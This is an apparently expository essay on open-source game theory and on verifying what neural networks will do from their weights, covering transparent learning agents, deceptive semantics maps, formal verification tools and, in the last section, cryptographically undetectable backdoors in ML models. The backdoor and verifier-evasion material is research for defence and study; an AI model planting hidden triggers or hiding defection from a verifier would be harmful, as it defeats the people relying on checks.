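At η = 1, the higher-scoring LOLA learner in each pair finished with an average payoff of 29.19 and the lower-scoring one with 28.74, where full cooperation would give 30. SOS learners at the same η did somewhat worse, averaging 26.98. Payoffs kept fluctuating after the first 200 steps, which Hutter takes as a sign that the learners were still trying to take advantage of each other.

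The learners' policies resembled εGroundedFairBot but did not match it exactly. Both learners learned to almost always cooperate after predicting cooperation. The learner with the higher payoff often defected when it acted independently. The other learner acted independently more often and sometimes cooperated even after predicting defection.

Hutter also tested whether naive learners could keep cooperating if they started out that way. He started s, u and c at about 95% and d at about 5%, where the formula gives a 66% chance of cooperation. Both naive and LOLA learners reached high levels of cooperation at first. The naive learners' cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps, while the LOLA learners' remained stable for all 1,000.

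The decline begins because the policies are so cooperative. At the start, b is about 0.86, well above one third, so each learner gains by cooperating more. It can do this by predicting the opponent less often and simply cooperating, but that lowers its own b, and with it the opponent's reason to cooperate. Once b falls below one third, the opponent gains by defecting. LOLA learners avoid this because they account for how their own leniency would affect the opponent's learning.

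The incentive to cooperate unconditionally can be strong. Hutter considers an opponent that plays like εGroundedFairBot 99% of the time and at random the other 1%. Against this opponent, the formula gives an unconditional cooperator 29.85, but εGroundedFairBot only about 21.6. With ε = 0.001, the chains of prediction are long, and one of the opponent's random moves is about five times as likely to end a chain as a deliberate decision to cooperate. Half of these random moves are defections, and each prediction further up the chain copies the defection. A very small ε limits what a defector can gain, but it also makes mutual cooperation fragile when the opponent is slightly noisy.

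Hutter found that an owner gained no advantage by giving its learner a larger η than the opponent's in a match between η = 3 and η = 1. Across all pairings of LOLA learners with η between 1 and 30, the average payoff fell below 27 only when both used 30, which gave them 23.89. An η of about 3 did close to the best possible against every opponent tested, and two such learners earned 29.79 each. Choosing η is therefore a much easier game for the owners than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

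*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports these results inaccurately. It cites Hutter's paper as showing that transparent reinforcement learning agents "do not converge to cooperative equilibria". That is true of his naive learners, but his LOLA and SOS learners did reach mutual cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* cites the same 2020 version of Hutter's paper and reports both results, so the later revision does not explain the discrepancy.

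### Who yields in chicken

The game of chicken is harder for these learners. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Hutter treats swerving as cooperation and keeps the payoffs of 40, 30 and 0, but gives each driver −30 if both go straight.

Two naive learners end up with one always swerving and the other always going straight. Small differences in their starting parameters determine which one swerves. Their average payoff is 20, compared with 30 if both swerved.

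An opponent-aware learner can also be more aggressive. It can stop predicting its opponent and commit to going straight, and because its policy is visible, the opponent learns to swerve. Hutter compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. In his experiments, an SOS learner with η = 3 did this to one with η = 1, whose average payoff was 0. The following table gives the row learner's average payoff in the final game for LOLA learners.

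| Row learner's η | Against η = 1 | Against η = 3 | Against η = 10 | Against η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| **3** | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| **10** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| **30** | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

Within the margin of error, η = 3 is a best response to every opponent in the table. But when both owners choose it, they each get 21.17, barely more than the average for naive learners.

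The results above use exact versions of LOLA and SOS, but the original papers proposed a simpler approximation. With this approximation and a large η, both learners ended up going straight and crashing, which is the worst outcome for both. Going straight is the better choice only if the other driver swerves more than three quarters of the time. Each learner anticipated that the other would take a large step towards swerving, so it moved towards going straight. SOS did not prevent this, because it keeps its update in line with the anticipated step even when the anticipation is wrong.

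This game has a good equilibrium. By Hutter's formula, two εGroundedFairBots would both swerve and earn 30 each, and neither could gain by changing its four probabilities. The difficulty is equilibrium selection, because the game has several equilibria and the players prefer different ones. Mutual transparency lets the players make their cooperation conditional, but it also lets one of them visibly commit not to yield, and it does not determine which they will learn. Hutter found more mutual cooperation when the players played chicken repeatedly and responded to past moves instead of predictions.

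### Larger networks, less transparency

Each policy in Hutter's experiments has four parameters, and a formula gives the exact probability of every action. The same formula shows how a small change in any parameter would affect both players' payoffs, which LOLA and SOS need to know. The experiments therefore assume perfect legibility, and the simulation guarantees fidelity. They show that learners can find cooperative policies under these conditions, but they do not show that one network could predict another from its weights.

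Several later experiments used larger networks but gave the players less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, the networks see only a noisy similarity score and play a more complex version of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation yields a payoff of −1 and full defection −5. When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning to respond to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection.

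The researchers next pretrained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. In 26 of 28 runs, the networks then settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. LOLA could also learn to cooperate in this setting, though less reliably. As in Hutter's experiments, ordinary learning did not find conditional cooperation without help, but here some of the cooperation lasted through the ordinary learning that followed.

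In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) made the transparency one-sided. They trained an agent against a "detective", a network that learns to respond as profitably as possible to the agent's policy, but the agent never reads the detective. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the detective simulates how the agent would act from the current position. The agent learns by working out how changes in its policy would change the detective's actions. The researchers discarded the detective after training and tested the agent against a separate opponent that used search to choose its moves. This opponent's best response was to cooperate fully with the agent, but it exploited agents trained with POLA, a successor to LOLA.

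Other methods do not need access to the opponent's policy during play. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule that uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It came first on average in a tournament that included chicken and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ahead of methods that observe the opponent's policy or parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk, Nasser and colleagues (2026) report cooperation between agents that infer each other's behaviour during play. Both approaches need a history of moves, so they do not help in a one-shot game between strangers.

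Shaping a large network is also difficult because many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and LOLA's predicted step depends on how the parameters represent the policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports one repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which LOLA agents always cooperated after mutual cooperation when a plain table represented the policy, but only 23% of the time with a "pre-conditioned" representation. POLA, which limits changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters, always cooperated after mutual cooperation with both representations.

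The step that Hutter's formula skips may be feasible for small networks. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a language model the 1,218 weights of recurrent networks that play repeated games. The model had to state each network's action after 15 histories of the opponent's moves, and it got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. It still did so in 13 of 15 replies after Crayton reordered, rescaled and padded the hidden units to disguise the network's structure. In a separate test, it recovered the complete strategy in 62 of 66 replies.

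These networks respond to an opponent's moves, not to its weights, and nobody had trained them to mislead the reader. The language model was also much worse at changing a network than at reading it, and repaired a planted fault in only 4 of 18 replies. A LOLA learner would need a skill closer to changing a network, because it has to know how a small change in the weights would change the action.

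## Games whose players see each other's parameters

Hutter's players respond to a prediction of what the other will do. Todorov and colleagues instead let each player's action depend directly on the parameters the other player has chosen. One evaluation of a formula gives both actions, so no regress can start. It remains an open question whether this dependence gives selfish players a reason to cooperate.

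### From parameters to actions

The model starts from an ordinary game with finitely many actions. Each player i chooses a parameter vector θᵢ, which is a list of real numbers. A *semantics map* φᵢ then turns the parameters of all the players into probabilities for player i's actions. With two players, player 1's expected payoff is

U₁(θ₁, θ₂) = u₁(φ₁(θ₁, θ₂), φ₂(θ₁, θ₂)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the original game. A game is closed-source if each player's map ignores the other players' parameters, and open-source otherwise.

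For a neural network, θᵢ would be the weights, and φᵢ would be everything that turns the weights into an action, including the architecture and any wrapper. The players choose only their parameters θᵢ, because the maps φᵢ are part of the rules of the game.

A *parametric program Nash equilibrium* is a program equilibrium in which players submit parameter vectors, so no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own vector. Todorov and colleagues assume that each player's set of possible vectors is closed, bounded and convex, and that the semantics maps are continuous. They use a theorem of Glicksberg to prove that, under these conditions, an equilibrium exists if players may choose their vectors at random.

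An equilibrium without randomisation also requires each player's payoff to be quasiconcave in its own parameters. This means that if two parameter vectors both give the player at least a certain payoff, so does every vector on the line between them. With a single parameter, the payoff can rise and then fall, but it can't have two separate peaks.

The bounds are necessary because a player might otherwise keep increasing a parameter indefinitely, gaining less each time. Continuity rules out the copy-check program, which switches from cooperation to defection if the other program differs from it at all. Neither result guarantees cooperation, since a closed-source Prisoner's Dilemma can meet all of these conditions and its equilibrium is defection.

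### The coupling threshold

To study learning, Todorov and colleagues give each player one parameter between −B and B and use the semantics map

p_own = σ(θ_own + γ·θ_other), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability of cooperating, and the coupling γ ≥ 0 measures how strongly a player's action responds to the other player's parameter. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, each player cooperates half the time.

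Suppose player 1 now raises θ₁ by a small amount δ. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so p₁ rises by δ/4 and p₂ rises by γδ/4. The increase in p₁ changes player 1's payoff at the rate (R + S − T − P)/2, which is negative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The increase in p₂ changes it at the rate (R + T − P − S)/2, which is positive. Together, the change in player 1's payoff is

(δ/8)·[(R + S − T − P) + γ(R + T − P − S)].

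This is positive exactly when γ exceeds

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the bracket is −3 + 7γ, so γ* = 3/7, or about 0.43. With Hutter's payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, it is −20 + 60γ, so γ* = 1/3. Above the threshold, even a naive learner that starts near zero will begin to cooperate more, because raising its own parameter makes its partner cooperate more.

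Todorov and colleagues checked the formula by simulating chicken, the stag hunt (in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does), and two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The predicted thresholds ranged from 0 for the stag hunt to 5/7 for the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma. They ran each game at 100 coupling values between 0 and 1.5, with 20 random starts near zero per value. Average cooperation after 600 learning steps crossed one half close to the predicted threshold.

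### From a local push to an equilibrium

The threshold describes the slope at a single point, and the incentive can change as the learners move away from it. If both players cooperate with probability p, the coupling they need in order to go on increasing their cooperation is

γ(p) = [p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)] / [p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P)].

For the default payoffs, this simplifies to (1 + p)/(4 − p). It is 1/4 near full defection, 3/7 at the midpoint and 2/3 near full cooperation. With γ = 0.5, two learners whose parameters all start at zero cooperate more at first, but stall when p reaches 2/3. With Hutter's payoffs, γ(p) is 1/3 at every p.

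Even if gradient learning pushes both parameters to the boundary, the end point may not be an equilibrium. Gradient learning responds only to the effect of small parameter changes, whereas at an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching to any other value. Todorov and colleagues therefore test the most cooperative point, (B, B), by holding one player's parameter at B and calculating the other player's payoff for every value from −B to B. The point is an equilibrium if B gives the highest payoff, which is guaranteed when the payoff never falls as the parameter rises. Because the two players are symmetric, testing one of them is enough.

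They ran the test with B = 5 and the default payoffs. The point (5, 5) passed at γ = 1.5 but failed at γ = 0.7, although 0.7 is well above 3/7. At γ = 0.7, a player does best by deviating to about −4.7. It then cooperates only 23% of the time while its partner still cooperates 85% of the time, and it earns 3.96 instead of 3.

Repeating the calculation for other couplings puts the change at about 0.94. The default payoffs with B = 5 therefore have three thresholds, which are easy to confuse.

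| Coupling γ above | What becomes true |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | Learners near the midpoint begin to cooperate more |
| 0.67 | Identical learners keep increasing their cooperation up to the boundary |
| 0.94 | Full cooperation at (5, 5) is an equilibrium |

A larger bound moves the last threshold closer to 1. To defect on a partner whose parameter is 5, a player has to lower its own parameter below −5γ, but the partner also defects once the player's parameter is below −5/γ. The player can therefore exploit its partner only with a parameter between −5/γ and −5γ, and this range exists only if γ is less than 1.

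### Each player steers the other

When the coupling is above 1, a player's parameter influences its partner's action more than the player's own. The following payoffs, with the row player's first, show the effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma at γ = 1.5.

| | Other chooses θ = 5 | Other chooses θ = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose θ = 5** | 3.00, 3.00 | 4.55, 0.31 |
| **Choose θ = −5** | 0.31, 4.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |

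Choosing 5 is better than choosing −5 whatever the other player does, so the game is no longer a dilemma. A player who chooses −5 against a partner who chooses 5 still cooperates 92% of the time, because the partner's parameter outweighs its own, and its −5 makes the partner defect 92% of the time. No parameter in the allowed range lets a player reliably defect against a partner who chooses 5.

Program games do not normally restrict players in this way. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) assume that for every action there is a program that always takes it. They prove from this that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomise is still an equilibrium of the program game, however much the programs can see. Mutual defection would therefore be an equilibrium under their assumption, but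 it is not one in the table, because either player can raise its payoff from 1 to 4.55 by switching from −5 to 5.

In the model, a strong enough dependence on the other player's parameter makes cooperation selfishly rational, but the players don't choose that dependence. Given the choice, a self-interested player would prefer to submit a program that ignores its partner and defects.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes another one-parameter game. Each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the difference between the two thresholds, plus random noise between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each player, is no greater than its own threshold. A player can therefore make sure it defects by submitting a threshold below zero. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets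 0.

If both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.9 cooperates 80% of the time, but its partner's cooperation also falls, to 90%. The deviator earns 2.9 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though both players can defect.

However, every other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and so is every pair of thresholds at or below zero. If both players have settled on 0.4, either one loses by raising or lowering its own threshold, so selfish learning does not lead them towards full cooperation. Once players are free to defect, transparency still supports full cooperation, but only as one of many equilibria.

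### Learning how to respond

Todorov and colleagues also let a small neural network shape the response. The probability of cooperating becomes

p_own = σ(α·θ_own + β·θ_other + h),

where h is the output of a network that receives only θ_own², θ_other² and the product θ_own·θ_other. All three are flat at zero, so h does not affect the slope there. For positive α, learners near the midpoint begin to cooperate more when β/α exceeds the same γ* as before. The network makes the response more flexible elsewhere, but its inputs are still just two numbers, so it does not have to read another network's weights.

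In experiments with fixed α and β, the neural version behaved like the original when β/α equalled γ. Todorov and colleagues then let α, β and the weights of h change during learning too. From a warm start, with α = 1 and β = 1.5, the learners reached the same high total payoffs as with fixed values. From a cold start, with both at zero, they did not reliably reach those payoffs. Selfish learning can thus fail to find cooperative semantics maps even when the class of maps includes them. In their abstract on the conference website, Todorov and colleagues accordingly limit the claim about learning to players "appropriately initialized".

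How to interpret this depends on whether the two players share α and β, which the paper leaves ambiguous. Neither symbol has a player index in the formula, which suggests that the players share them. But the appendix lists both, along with the weights of h, among the quantities learned "for each player", and describes updates that follow each player's own payoff.

If each player has its own copy of α and β, player 1's copy affects only p₁, because player 2 responds to θ₁ and not to what player 1 does with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lowering p₁ without changing p₂ always raises player 1's payoff, so every selfish change to player 1's α or β is a step towards defection. A warm start could still end in cooperation, because σ flattens out as p₁ approaches 1 and the incentive to change α and β becomes tiny. The higher learning rate for θ₁ and θ₂, 20 times that for α and β, also helps.

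If the players share α and β, changing either one affects both players' cooperation. Suppose each update adds the two players' gradients. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, α and β would then both start to move from zero in proportion to θ₁ + θ₂, which makes both players more cooperative whether that sum is positive or negative. Cold starts should then usually succeed. The reported failures therefore suggest that each player has its own copy of α and β, though they do not prove it.

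Separate copies would also match what happened to Hutter's naive learners, who adjusted their own response rules and ended up defecting.

### Disclosing parameters without their meaning

So far, both players have known both semantics maps. The next example, which is not from Todorov and colleagues, shows what can happen when a player discloses its parameter but not its map.

Parameters range from −3 to 3, and the payoffs are the defaults. Player 2 uses a coupling of 1 and assumes that player 1 does too. Both disclose θ = 3. If the assumption were correct, each would cooperate with probability σ(3 + 3) = σ(6), or 99.75%, and earn almost 3. The point (3, 3) would also pass the boundary test. When both players use a coupling of 1, they always cooperate with the same probability, so neither can exploit the other.

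But player 1 secretly uses a coupling of −3.

| | Calculation | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | σ(3 − 3·3) = σ(−6) | 0.25% | 4.99 |
| Player 2 | σ(3 + 1·3) = σ(6) | 99.75% | 0.01 |

Player 1 has disclosed the most cooperative-looking parameter available, and its decision does depend on that number. Player 2 still cannot predict the decision, because the same number can lead to cooperation under one map and defection under another. If player 2 knew the hidden coupling, it could submit −3 instead. Player 1 would then almost always cooperate, while player 2 would cooperate half the time and earn 4.

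Weights have the same problem. A player who discloses them but keeps the wrapper private could, for example, reverse the final output.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They say a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it submits, any input to that program and any action, it can substitute a program that takes that action on that input and that its opponent cannot tell apart from the original. If both players have undetectable deviations, equilibria without randomisation produce only the outcomes that such equilibria produce in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

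To prove this, suppose the players are in equilibrium, and player 1 considers switching to an indistinguishable program that takes the best action against player 2's current one. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it does the same thing. No switch can raise player 1's payoff in equilibrium, so player 1 must already be taking its best action. The same is true of player 2. This argument also applies to players who disclose θ but can secretly choose any semantics map, however precisely they report θ.

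### Towards real networks

Disclosing the semantics maps would prevent this deception, but a player with more than one parameter may be able to exploit its opponent without hiding anything. Suppose player 1 has a second parameter ω₁ that shifts only its own output, so that p₁ = σ(θ₁ + ω₁ + γθ₂), while player 2 still responds only to θ₁. Here ω₁ acts like an output bias that the opponent's network does not take as input. Player 1 can defect by lowering ω₁ while keeping θ₁ fixed, and player 2 still cooperates. This works however large γ is, even though both parameters and both maps are public.

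In a network with many weights, this can happen whenever some small change makes the network cooperate less without making its partner cooperate less. If both players' actions are uncertain and their parameters are not at a bound, an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires that no such change exists. The partner would have to respond, in the right proportion, to every weight that affects the network's action. A single coupling or ratio β/α cannot express this condition for a whole network.

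Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that they assume full access to parameters and study only one-shot games, mostly with two symmetric players. They propose extending the work to partial or noisy transparency, asymmetric semantics, larger populations, games that unfold over time, and certifiable properties instead of full disclosure.

Duclaux and colleagues have begun to study partial transparency, though with eight short programs instead of networks. One is a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Each program receives only the probability that its opponent is each of the eight, and cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove.

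Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% of the probability and the information reflected how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs spread. Cooperation needed a transparency of 0.14 when programs required only 50%, and full transparency when they required certainty.

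These figures depend on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold. The setup also treats the behaviour of all eight programs as known in advance, so the only uncertainty is which one the opponent is. The results therefore do not apply to a network whose behaviour nobody has worked out.

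Certifiable properties would be the most direct way to deal with many parameters. If player 2 could check a proof that player 1's whole network, with its semantics map, cooperates in this match, it would not have to respond to θ₁ and ω₁ separately. If player 1 lowered ω₁ far enough to defect, no such proof would be possible, and player 2 could defect as well.

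## Verifying what a network will do from its weights

In the one-shot game, player 2 may not need a proof, because it can run player 1's bare weights on its own submission. This works only if the input is known in advance. In a repeated game, the network will respond to histories that have not happened yet, and a network that negotiates for its owner will meet situations that neither side has listed. Player 2 then has to establish that the network cooperates across a set of situations, including untested ones.

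Player 2 can test the network on a sample of situations, prove a statement about its weights, or try to work out how it makes decisions, which is the aim of interpretability research. Only a proof covers every situation in the set. Tests support a statistical claim about situations drawn in the same way, and an explanation of how the network makes decisions guarantees nothing until someone turns it into a proof.

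### Testing a sample

Suppose player 2 draws 3,000 situations at random and the network cooperates in all of them. A network that defects in a share p of situations drawn this way would pass the test with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is below 5% if p is 0.1% or more. Player 2 can therefore be fairly confident that the network defects in fewer than one in a thousand such situations. But player 2 has learned almost nothing about situations that this method would hardly ever draw, and an owner who plans to defect would choose one of those to defect in.

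A verifier can test every input only when the set of possible inputs is very small. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), any verifier that sees only a network's outputs and must never approve a bad network needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token messages.

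Language models add a further difficulty because they usually generate text by random sampling, so one prompt has many possible answers. If the answer is one token, "cooperate" or "defect", a single pass through the network gives its exact probability. If the model reasons in writing first, the probability of cooperation is a sum over every text it might write. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a method for computing sound bounds on such sums, which include the improbable outputs that sampling seldom finds. Its evaluation covers privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text in five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

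Such a bound suits the one-shot game, where the prompt is known. When the prompt is unknown, the probability of failure depends on the distribution of situations, which the opponent may be able to influence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that earlier methods for finding rare failures in language models gave only estimates, with no guarantee of their accuracy.

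### Bounding a two-unit network

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the verification problem in a standard form. The verifier is given a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of forbidden outputs, and must show that Φ(x) is outside S for every x in X. In an open-source game, X would be the set of situations and S the outputs that count as defection.

One of the six-parameter networks discussed earlier has the output

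3·max(0, 2x − 1) + 2·max(0, 3 − x),

and cooperates when this is positive. Suppose x measures how much is at stake, on a scale from 0 to 4. There are infinitely many values of x, so no amount of testing covers them all. A proof can instead carry the whole range through the network and work out the lowest output that could result.

The simplest method tracks a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. When x runs from 0 to 4, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 7, so the first unit's value after the ReLU lies between 0 and 7. The second unit's value lies between 0 and 3.

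| Range of x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Lowest output these allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 to 7 | 0 to 1 | 9 |

The first row does not prove that the network cooperates, because cooperation requires an output above 0 and the row's lower bound is not above 0. That bound combines the lowest value of unit 1, which requires x to be at most 0.5, with the lowest value of unit 2, which requires x to be at least 3, so no single x can produce both. Splitting the range in half tightens the bounds enough that the other two rows together prove the network cooperates at every stake from 0 to 4.

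A better method gets there without splitting. Since max(0, z) is never less than z, the output is never less than

3(2x − 1) + 2(3 − x) = 4x + 3,

which is at least 3 on this range. The true minimum is 5, at x = 0.5. This bound is tighter than the first because it remembers that both units depend on the same x.

Many verifiers use zonotopes to keep the same kind of record for networks with many inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus movements in several directions, each scaled by its own number between −1 and 1. With x = 2 + 2ε, the two units receive 3 + 4ε and 1 − 2ε, and the shared ε shows that one rises as the other falls.

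Bounds like these are sound but incomplete. If the lower bound on the output is positive, the network certainly cooperates. If not, the verifier has to split the problem further or find an actual input on which the network defects.

In principle, a verifier can always get an exact answer for a ReLU network. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the verifier fixes which one happens at every unit, the whole network is linear and easy to check. But the number of cases doubles with each unit, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

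Katz, Barrett and colleagues built *Reluplex* (2017) to avoid checking most of these cases. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the method extends the simplex algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, fixes the inconsistency during the search, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* also credits Katz and colleagues with proving that this kind of verification is NP-hard. One test set in a yearly contest for verification tools shows why. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its networks, which have one hidden layer and each encode a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables. Some input produces a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast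 on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

This is a worst-case statement. Four of the thirteen tools in the contest settled all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### What current tools can handle

Verification has become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Checking their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

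The overall winner of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like the one above with repeated splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results for five of the test sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within given limits | 6 | 6 | 12 |
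| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice obeys given rules over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image leave its label the same | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels leave the label the same | 18 | 0 | 18 |

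A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The proofs for VGGNet16 cover small changes to particular images, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters and only two or three layers, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsettled. Current language models are also transformers, and they are vastly larger.

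The controllers are the closest comparison for a player who has to rely on a network in every situation, because their safety conditions must hold everywhere within the limits. But each controller's state is only two to six numbers. The sentence classifier comes closest to language, but its input is 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from the text, and the proofs don't cover that model. Attempts at a proof also failed more often than they succeeded, although the designers had trained the classifier to resist such changes.

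A verifier can also be wrong. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 transformer problems, but the designers of that test set had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore not reveal when a tool wrongly reports a proof. Across the main track, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, though an AI coding assistant wrote it over two months.

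Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds numbers, so an output very close to zero can come out with the wrong sign. A reader can guard against small discrepancies by requiring a margin, such as an output above 0.01 instead of above 0.

These errors matter more in a game than in a contest, because an owner who knows which verifier the other player uses can search for a network that the verifier gets wrong. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. Players would then have to trust only the checking program, which is much simpler.

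The owner can also make verification more likely to succeed by using *certified training*, which adjusts a network's weights during learning for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network trained this way classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of all test images, a verifier could also prove that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 would not alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57.2% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35.5%.

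Making a network's behavior provable takes a lot of work, but an owner who gains from being trusted has a reason to do it. The reader would only have to check the proof, and could defect against any network that came without one.

### Proofs that start from an explanation

General verifiers don't use information about how a network solves its task. Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), asked whether using such information makes proofs shorter. Their networks were transformers with a single attention layer, trained to pick out the largest of K numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have also used this method.

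Running a network on every possible input proves what it does, but if the inputs are lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are about 16.8 million of them. If an interpretability researcher finds that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof might instead compare the attention that each pair of values receives, which takes only 2,016 comparisons, and bound how much the rest of the network could disturb the result.

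Gross and colleagues found that understanding a network better led to more efficient proofs. They could also grade an explanation by how tight a bound it gave, since a wrong explanation gives a loose one. They could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention layer copies.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, and the remainder has no pattern that a proof could use. A short proof therefore has to assume the worst case for each piece of the remainder, and these worst cases compound until the bound is useless, even if the errors would mostly cancel in practice. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case. That may be reasonable when a network's owner has nothing to hide, but an opponent could put its defection in the part that the explanation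 leaves out.

Proofs about real language models establish much narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), but only within small neighbourhoods of particular inputs.

*BlockCert* (2025) examines TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, one block at a time. It measures each block's error on a set of demanding prompts and combines these errors into a bound for the whole model. The bound assumes that no block can magnify a small error by more than a certain factor. *BlockCert* cannot prove this for every block and every input, and it explicitly does not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

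### Backdoors that no efficient reader can find

So far the difficulty has been the amount of computation required, which better tools might reduce. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that in some cases no efficient method can detect a backdoor from a network's weights, if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

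A customer might pay someone else to train a classifier. The trainer could deliver one that works well but keep a secret key to a backdoor. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

| Classifiers covered | What the reader can see | Assumption |
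|---|---|---|
| Any | Outputs on inputs of the reader's choice | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features, a method that learns only how to weight randomly chosen features | Everything, including weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices are hard in the worst case |
| ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Everything, including weights and training data | Finding a hidden clique in a random graph is hard on average |

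The first result, which is the broadest, is that without the key, nobody who only queries the classifier can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoor has changed its answer. But this result does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a reader who has the weights. In the other two cases, even a reader with full access cannot detect the backdoor. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, and the backdoor stays hidden even if the trainer reveals those numbers.

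The paper shows that white-box access is not enough, in general, to verify what a network will do. Neither of its stronger results covers a transformer, or any other network with several trained layers, so the paper doesn't prove that nobody can ever verify a language model from its weights.

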